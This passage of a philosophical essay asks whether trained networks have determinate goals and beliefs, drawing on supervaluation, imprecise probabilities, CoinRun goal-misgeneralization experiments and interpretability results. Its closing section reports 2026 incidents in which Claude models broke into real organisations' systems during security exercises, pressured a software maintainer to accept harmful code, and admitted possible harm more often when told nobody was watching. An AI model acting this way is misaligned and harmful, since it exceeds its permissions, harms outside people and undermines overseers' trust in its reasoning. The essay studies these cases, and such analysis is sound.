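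Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if we can exclude at least one act on every model that fits its behaviour, and strongly predictable if we can exclude all acts but one. The medical system is neither, but our robot is weakly predictable when the lamp is at the window, since no candidate sends the parcel to the bin. Observing a system in more environments can make it more predictable. But if the system learns that something has changed but not how, no amount of past behaviour excludes any act. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned to value something closely related to recovery instead of recovery itself. This makes predictions less certain, but we can still set some limits if we know how closely the two are related.

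Bellot and colleagues describe what an observer can't find out, and there may still be a fact about which model the system has. If there is no such fact, we can describe the system's beliefs with a set of probability functions, as philosophers already do for people whose opinions are imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee in which each member has precise opinions and the committee as a whole represents the person's beliefs.

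A committee whose members hold every probability between 0 and 1 has trouble learning, because evidence changes each member's opinion but the committee as a whole still holds every probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the lamp is either always on the desk or there on a random half of days, and the robot sees it there ten days in a row. These sightings are certain on the first hypothesis and have a probability of 1 in 1,024 on the second, so each member multiplies its odds on the first hypothesis by 1,024. A member who started with even odds is now more than 99.9 per cent sure that the lamp is always there. But a member who started with odds of 1 to 1,024 has only reached even odds, and one who started with odds of about 1 to a million is still almost sure that the first hypothesis is false.

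Rinard's *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* uses this failure to learn to argue against the view that people without relevant evidence should spread their confidence over the whole range. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses the same problem for people who include every probability function compatible with their evidence. A network's admissible set can have a similar problem, because we defined it to include every candidate that fits the facts. If those facts leave the network's starting probabilities completely open, "It now thinks that the lamp is probably always on the desk" is indeterminate after ten days and would still be after a thousand.

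Narrower sets do not have this problem. If all the members start with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, then after ten sightings they are all at least 99 per cent sure. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that evidence can narrow a large class of imprecise opinions in this way. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, instead proposes placing requirements on the committee as a whole and not just on each member.

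Even on the widest set, some claims about what the robot has learned are supertrue. Every member that started with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 became more confident that the lamp is always on the desk, so we can say that the robot did too, though not how confident it is. Comparisons between a system's earlier and later states may therefore hold on all the candidates even when claims about either state alone do not.

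### All the candidates or most of them

Supertruth can seem too strict a standard. An attribution that is true on a thousand candidates and false on one has the same status as an attribution on which the candidates are evenly divided. *Degree supervaluational logic* (Williams 2010) develops a more flexible version of supervaluation, building on proposals by Lewis, Hans Kamp and Dorothy Edgington. This version assigns a weight to each part of the admissible set, and a claim's degree of determinacy is the total weight of the candidates on which it is true.

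If we weight the robot's three original goals equally, "It wants the parcel on the desk" is determinate to degree 1/3. When the lamp is at the window, "It can get what it wants by carrying the parcel to the desk" is determinate to degree 2/3. "It has one of these three goals" still has degree 1, and "It wants the parcel on the desk and does not want it there" still has degree 0.

Williams explains that these degrees could also guide our confidence. Field proposed that we should have no confidence in any of the three goals if we are sure that the matter is indeterminate. On the rival view, our confidence in a claim should match its degree of determinacy, which would give each goal a confidence of 1/3. The rival view is easier to combine with ordinary probability theory.

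Accepting every attribution that is true on most of the candidates can lead us to a conclusion that is false on all of them. For example, the claims that the robot does not want the parcel on the desk, does not want it by the lamp and does not want the log to read "delivered" are each determinate to degree 2/3, but together they imply that the robot has none of these goals. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent does not solve the problem, which recurs with a hundred equally weighted candidates. The strict standard avoids it, because if two claims are true on every candidate, so is their conjunction.

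Williams finds that degrees also have strange effects on logic once we can talk about them. Suppose we count a conclusion as following from a premise if it can never be less determinate than the premise. The premise "It wants the parcel on the desk, and this is determinate to degree exactly 1/2" can only have degree 0 or 1/2. When it has degree 1/2, so do both "It wants the parcel on the desk" and "It does not want the parcel on the desk". So each follows from the premise, but their conjunction does not. Williams argues that such results disrupt ordinary reasoning less than they appear to.

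Justifying the weights is harder. Giving every candidate the same weight repeats the mistake of measuring a set by its number of members. If we again replace the desk goal with a thousand versions, the desk goals together have a weight of 1,000/1,002, although nothing about the robot has changed. Williams accepts that it is controversial whether there is any correct way to count infinite sets.

We could instead weight the candidates by how well they fit the facts, which is one of Williams's suggestions for indeterminate language, but this makes sense only if we include interpretations that are nearly as good as the best. Lewis would count only the best as candidates, and if they all fit equally well, weighting by fit gives us no reason to prefer one to another. Weighting by simplicity is no better, at least with Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, which can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

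We would need a further argument to show that the frequencies in the robot's behaviour measure how determinate a single goal is. Suppose that when the lamp is at the window, the robot takes the parcel to the desk on 70 per cent of days and to the window on 30 per cent, and that when the log is unlocked, it edits the log on 20 per cent of days. We could give the lamp goal a weight of 0.3, the log goal 0.2 and the desk goal the remaining 0.5. These weights would be based on the robot's behaviour and could help us predict it. But they measure how often the robot acts as if it had each goal, and the robot could show the same frequencies if it had a definite goal each day and that goal changed between days.

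Weighting the situations is easier to justify than weighting the candidates. If the lamp moves on its own in 1 per cent of deliveries and the log is unlocked in another 1 per cent, the candidates agree about the best act in 98 per cent of deliveries. This figure depends only on how the office works, so we don't have to decide how much each candidate counts. A company could reasonably rely on it if a lost parcel is cheap to replace. If the robot delivers medicine, disagreement in the other 2 per cent of deliveries might matter more than agreement in the rest.

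Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they have no probabilities for the reward functions in their set. We are usually in the same position with an indeterminate goal, and we are less likely to find suitable weights, because there is no true goal for the probabilities to be about. A coarser claim that holds on every candidate is therefore better than an exact one that holds on most of them. "It wants the parcel on the desk" holds on one of the robot's three original goals, while "It will take the parcel to the desk as long as the lamp stays there and the log is locked" holds on all three, and people in the office can use it to work out what to leave alone.

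## What trained networks show about the range of candidates

We simply supposed that the parcel robot's behaviour favoured no single goal. Researchers can test whether a real network's behaviour does by changing the environment and running the network again, and they can read every number inside a small network. They do not use Field's or Lewis's ideas, so we apply those ideas to their results. We again stipulate that the networks have no experience.

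### Wanting the coin or running to the right

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns reward, and the only reward here was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the character still went skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

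This leaves at least two candidate goals, reaching the end wall and moving right. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The character reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time.

| Level | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the end wall | If the goal is to move right | What the character did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
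| coin beside the end wall (training) | runs to the end | runs to the end | runs to the end | ran to the end |
| coin elsewhere | goes to the coin | runs to the end | runs to the end | usually ran to the end |
| coin elsewhere, passable end wall | goes to the coin | stops at the wall | goes through the wall | went through the wall |

Moving the coin did not change the network's weights, so the network was disposed to run past a coin before anyone tested it. If dispositions bear on content, "It wants the coin" was never true on any candidate. The tests reduced the researchers' ignorance of the goal.

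The network kept going when it reached the end wall. This counts against saying that it wants coins but recognises one only if it lies by that wall, which is another case of adjusting a belief to save a desire. A network with that goal should have stopped there and looked for the coin.

A theory based only on the history of rewards gives a less definite answer. Every rewarded run in training was both a run to the right and a run to the coin, much as every fly the frog caught was also food. The reward record would have been the same for a network that learned to pursue the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) describes such a network, which received rewards only in levels with the coin at the end, then kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about rewards there, and came to pursue the coin. So whether the original network's goal is indeterminate between the coin and the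 right-hand side depends on whether the theory counts the network's dispositions or only its rewards.

Small changes in training can also make the network more disposed to pursue the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at a random position in 2 per cent of training levels made the character much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which a network trained with the coin only in the rightmost fifth of the level pursued it wherever it appeared.

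Some of the other experiments by Langosco and colleagues leave candidates that nobody has yet separated. In one, they trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Its goal may be yellow things in general, or it may be a yellow line, with a yellow gem as a substitute when there is no such line. Testing it in a maze with both a yellow line and a yellow gem could help to decide, so for now this is also a case of ignorance.

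In another game, the character needed keys to open chests and earned rewards only for the chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Perhaps its goal is to collect keys for their own sake, or perhaps its goal is to open chests and it still treats keys as scarce. We could remove all the chests and see whether it still collects keys.

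CoinRun offers one possible case of real indeterminacy. The trained system has an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates the remaining reward. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from the game. Its estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. In the levels with the passable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went straight through. The actor's behaviour therefore fits the goal of moving right, while the critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall.

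Running the game again won't settle what goal the system as a whole has, because we already know what each part does. We have some reason to favour the actor's goal, since only the actor moves the character and the critic's job was to help train it. If that reason isn't good enough, the system's goal is indeterminate between the two parts' goals, neither of which is the coin. Lewis expected this kind of indeterminacy when no interpretation fits everything.

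The network may also have no goal and just follow a fixed set of moves. Langosco and colleagues tested a way of telling these possibilities apart in a simple grid. They calculated how probable a path would be if an agent were heading for one of the squares, and how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. A path that led competently to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck when the starting point changed had a probability of 0.07. These figures depend on how likely we assume each goal and rule to be at the outset, and Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in complex environments. But the method shows how a network's behaviour could make "It has a goal" a substantive claim.

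### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The CoinRun researchers mostly studied networks from the outside. Looking inside a network can add candidates instead of narrowing them down. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which means answering yes if exactly one of its two inputs is on.

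There are several ways to work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One algorithm checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another checks whether the left input is on without the right, or the right without the left. Méloux and colleagues wanted to know which algorithm the network used and where each step took place. The network was small enough for them to examine every part.

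Researchers found 85 parts of a trained network that could each do the whole task with the rest of the network removed. Each part had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were computing, for a total of 45,543. The researchers also worked in reverse, choosing two algorithms in advance and looking for places where the network might carry out their steps. They tested each place by copying its activity from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the answer changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to fit them to the network, counting both algorithms.

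We can see how one neuron gets several interpretations by inventing some activity levels for it.

| Inputs | Neuron's activity | "At least one is on" (activity above 0.5) | "Both are on" (activity above 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| both off | 0.2 | no | no |
| one on | 0.9 | yes | no |
| both on | 1.6 | yes | yes |

Both interpretations are consistent with everything the neuron does. They differ only in where we draw the line between its "yes" and its "no".

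Larger networks had more interpretations. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting with parts of the network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median found by starting with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the numbers, but adding tasks beyond four did not reduce them further. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 parts of its last few layers that could each do the work of those layers.

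The researchers knew every weight and could run the exclusive-or network on every combination of inputs, so ordinary ignorance can't explain these results. The tests they applied do not narrow the explanations to one. To conclude that there is no fact about which algorithm the network uses, we would also have to assume that nothing beyond these tests bears on the matter.

There may be less indeterminacy than the numbers suggest. If two parts of a network can each do the task, the network may be doing it twice, which involves no indeterminacy. Some of the other disagreement may come from interpreting each neuron's activity as either yes or no. Our invented neuron is probably best described as tracking how many inputs are on, and both interpretations in the table follow from that. Méloux and colleagues consider stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the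 network that it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, because rival explanations may differ by only one component.

On all 45,543 candidate interpretations, the network answers yes when exactly one input is on. The candidates differ in the steps they assign between input and answer. These differences matter to someone who wants to alter the network or predict how it would behave if damaged, but hardly matter to someone who only uses its answers.

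### Mappings that do the network's work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that there are even more candidates if we allow any mapping between a network's states and an algorithm's steps. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs the task.

The most important assumption is that no two inputs produce the same state in any layer. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then identify the input from that state, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and put the network into a state that produces the matching answer. This also requires that some state produces each possible answer. The remaining assumptions are that the inputs can be listed, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in order, and that the network already gives the right answers.

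Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the last assumption isn't always needed in practice. They used language models of different sizes and sentences like "Anna and Ben found a map, and Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Anna". A simple algorithm for this task finds the name that appears twice and outputs the other. With a complicated mapping, this algorithm fitted the models perfectly under the same kind of swapping test, even before training, when their weights were random. It also fitted trained models that were too small to learn the task, though less well.

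We shouldn't conclude that a random network detects which name comes up twice, because the mapping supplies that content, just as our own code would if we let a stone's temperature stand for a number of rabbits. We have good reason to exclude such mappings, since admitting them would give wildly indeterminate content to even an untrained network, and to many things that nobody would think of interpreting.

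It is harder to say on what grounds we can reject a mapping. Sutter and colleagues found that a mapping learned with one set of names did badly with a different set, so we can reject that mapping because it doesn't fit what the network would do in other cases. But they also proved that some mapping fits every possible input, including the new names, and no further facts about the network's answers could exclude that one. We would have to object that it is too complicated, much as Lewis objected to unnatural contents, or that the network never uses the information in the way the mapping implies.

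One option is to allow only linear mappings, which, roughly, can rotate a network's space of activity but not bend it. With these, the name algorithm fit almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, and the fit improved roughly as the model's skill did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the restriction, and other researchers have found that networks store some information non-linearly. Their theorem therefore shows that the size of the admissible set depends on a limit to complexity that no experiment has established, not that content is wildly open. If no fact fixes that limit exactly, mappings near it are neither clearly candidates nor clearly excluded.

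### What capable networks have in common

Language models can turn a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models generally produce quite different lists for the same text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues describe a way to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of texts that both models have processed. They train the translator to meet two main requirements. An embedding translated into the other model's form and back should match the original, and translated embeddings should be indistinguishable from the other model's own.

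A translator of this kind can use only the overall arrangement of the embeddings, such as which ones lie close together. To the extent that it works, the two models must arrange texts in similar ways, although nobody designed them to match. This would be surprising if a network's internal organisation were arbitrary.

A shared arrangement still doesn't settle what the embeddings are about. If we reinterpret one model's embeddings so that those about rabbits are about foxes, those about foxes are about stones, and so on, we can reinterpret the other model's in the same way, and the translation between them will work as well as before. If the arrangement is symmetrical, as with i and −i, a translator that exchanged the two throughout would also meet both requirements. But exact symmetries are probably rare in the embeddings of ordinary language, so the method narrows down how a network's contents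 relate to one another. If causal links settled what a few embeddings were about, the arrangement might settle many of the rest.

Richens and colleagues argue in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment works. They show how to recover an approximate version of this model from the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

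Suppose the office chute now delivers 70 per cent of parcels, and we are about to send ten. For each number from 0 to 9, we ask a capable robot to bet on whether more than that many will arrive. For six, the better bet is "more than six", which has a probability of 65 per cent. For seven, it is "at most seven", with a probability of 62 per cent. If the robot switches its bet at seven and treats each parcel alike, we can infer that it takes the chute's success rate to be between about 0.65 and 0.74. If we send a hundred parcels and it switches at 70, the range shrinks to between about 0.694 and 0.704.

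We could not rule out that the chess program wants to lose, because we considered only one move, but the robot's many bets do rule out the corresponding interpretation. Suppose the robot wants to lose its bets and chooses winning ones because its beliefs are mistaken. It must then believe that six or fewer will probably arrive when it bets on "more than six", and that more than seven will probably arrive when it bets on "at most seven". No consistent set of probabilities allows both.

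This is the best evidence so far that a network's abilities can narrow down what it believes. Some indeterminacy remains, because we assumed that the robot understood the bets and chose sensible means to its goals. Someone who doubts that an unconscious network's preferences are about parcels will also doubt that its model is about the chute.

Chalmers would like researchers to build systems that continuously log an AI system's attitudes, as in the short record of what a chess program might be thinking. Such a log must record both what each state is about and whether it is a belief, a goal or something else. Most of the methods we have looked at find, at best, a piece of information inside a network. Chalmers also considers the reasoning that a language model may write out before it acts as a possible source for a log, but events in 2026 showed that such reasoning can be badly misleading.

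### Did the models believe that nobody could be harmed?

In 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' computer systems. Each happened during a security exercise in which a model had to find secret information belonging to a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

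Claude Mythos 5, the model that worries Anthropic most, repeatedly wrote that everything around it was a simulation. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents largely to mistaken beliefs of this kind. In September, it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements about them.

The rival explanation is that the model was indifferent to whether it harmed anyone. To compare the two explanations, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record of the incident, with some of the preceding text changed, and watched what it did next. The percentages in the table's first row come from restarts just before the model committed to its harmful plan.

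| Change to the record | If it was careful but mistaken | If it was indifferent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| added signs that the systems were real | should act less often | should carry on | said far more often that they might be real (88% instead of about 11%), but acted about as often (45%) |
| added a plain statement that the system was real | should stop | should carry on | never used the original plan, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to carry it out |

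Neither explanation fits both results in its simple form. Certainty that nobody was real can't alone explain why the model attacked without hesitation while acknowledging that they might be, and complete indifference can't explain why it responded to the plain statement.

More moderate versions of both remain possible. Researchers once asked Mythos 5 for the probability that a target was real, and it answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent. Since a change in belief can offset a change in desire, we could interpret the model as thinking harm unlikely and caring about it a fair amount, or as thinking harm quite likely and caring very little.

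Other tests make it hard to accept that the model was simply and sincerely mistaken. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real for only about 1 per cent of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence, but not during the task. It also admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when told that nobody overseeing it would read them, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs of unspoken doubt in places, but it treats these as weak evidence, partly because one of the tools sometimes produces fabricated output.

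The model's concern about its limits also faded quickly. A reminder to leave outside systems alone stopped it 90 per cent of the time if it came just before the next step, but only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier. There may be no single degree of concern that fits the model's behaviour throughout. Perhaps its attitudes changed from step to step but were definite at each one, as Kitcher thought the reference of Priestley's words was each time he used them. Or perhaps several degrees of concern, each a compromise, fit its behaviour equally well.

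Two of the other incidents fit the idea of a mistaken belief better. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but said in 75 per cent of its answers that it had permission to be there. More evidence that the company was real barely changed what it did. A notice denying access reduced the share of replays in which it acted against the company from about 69 per cent to 23 per cent, and a firmer instruction reduced it to zero. Its belief about permission therefore seems to have mattered, although it almost never checked that belief. When researchers asked who had given it permission, it always said it had none.

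An unreleased research model broke into several outside systems but stopped when it recognised a real company's name. It stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point. It always stopped when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and never when they inserted one that the internet was simulated. When they offered it an approved way to abandon the exercise at the point where its original target had shut down, it always accepted within four turns, so finishing the task cannot have been its only goal.

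The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, had a similar incident with Mythos 5 in July. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and, as Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), had not told it to stay off the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model tried to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting harmful code. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

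Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of this exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 again often reasoned, with invalid arguments, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This is strong but not conclusive evidence against the idea that it attacked only because it thought no real people were involved, since the state that produces an answer to a direct question may not be the one that guides the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

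In August, the institute's researchers still did not know how far Mythos 5 had believed it was in a fictional test. Some of this was ignorance that later experiments reduced and further ones may reduce more. Anthropic's replays usually covered only a few steps, and they started from records that already contained misconduct, which may have encouraged more. But if, after every possible test, Mythos 5 would still treat the same evidence as real in one context and simulated in another, there may be no single answer to whether it believed its targets were real.

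According to all the surviving explanations, the model was trying to complete the exercise and would go ahead despite clear signs that other people's systems were real. Anthropic found no evidence of any goal beyond completing the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Testers can follow this advice without first deciding what the model believed.
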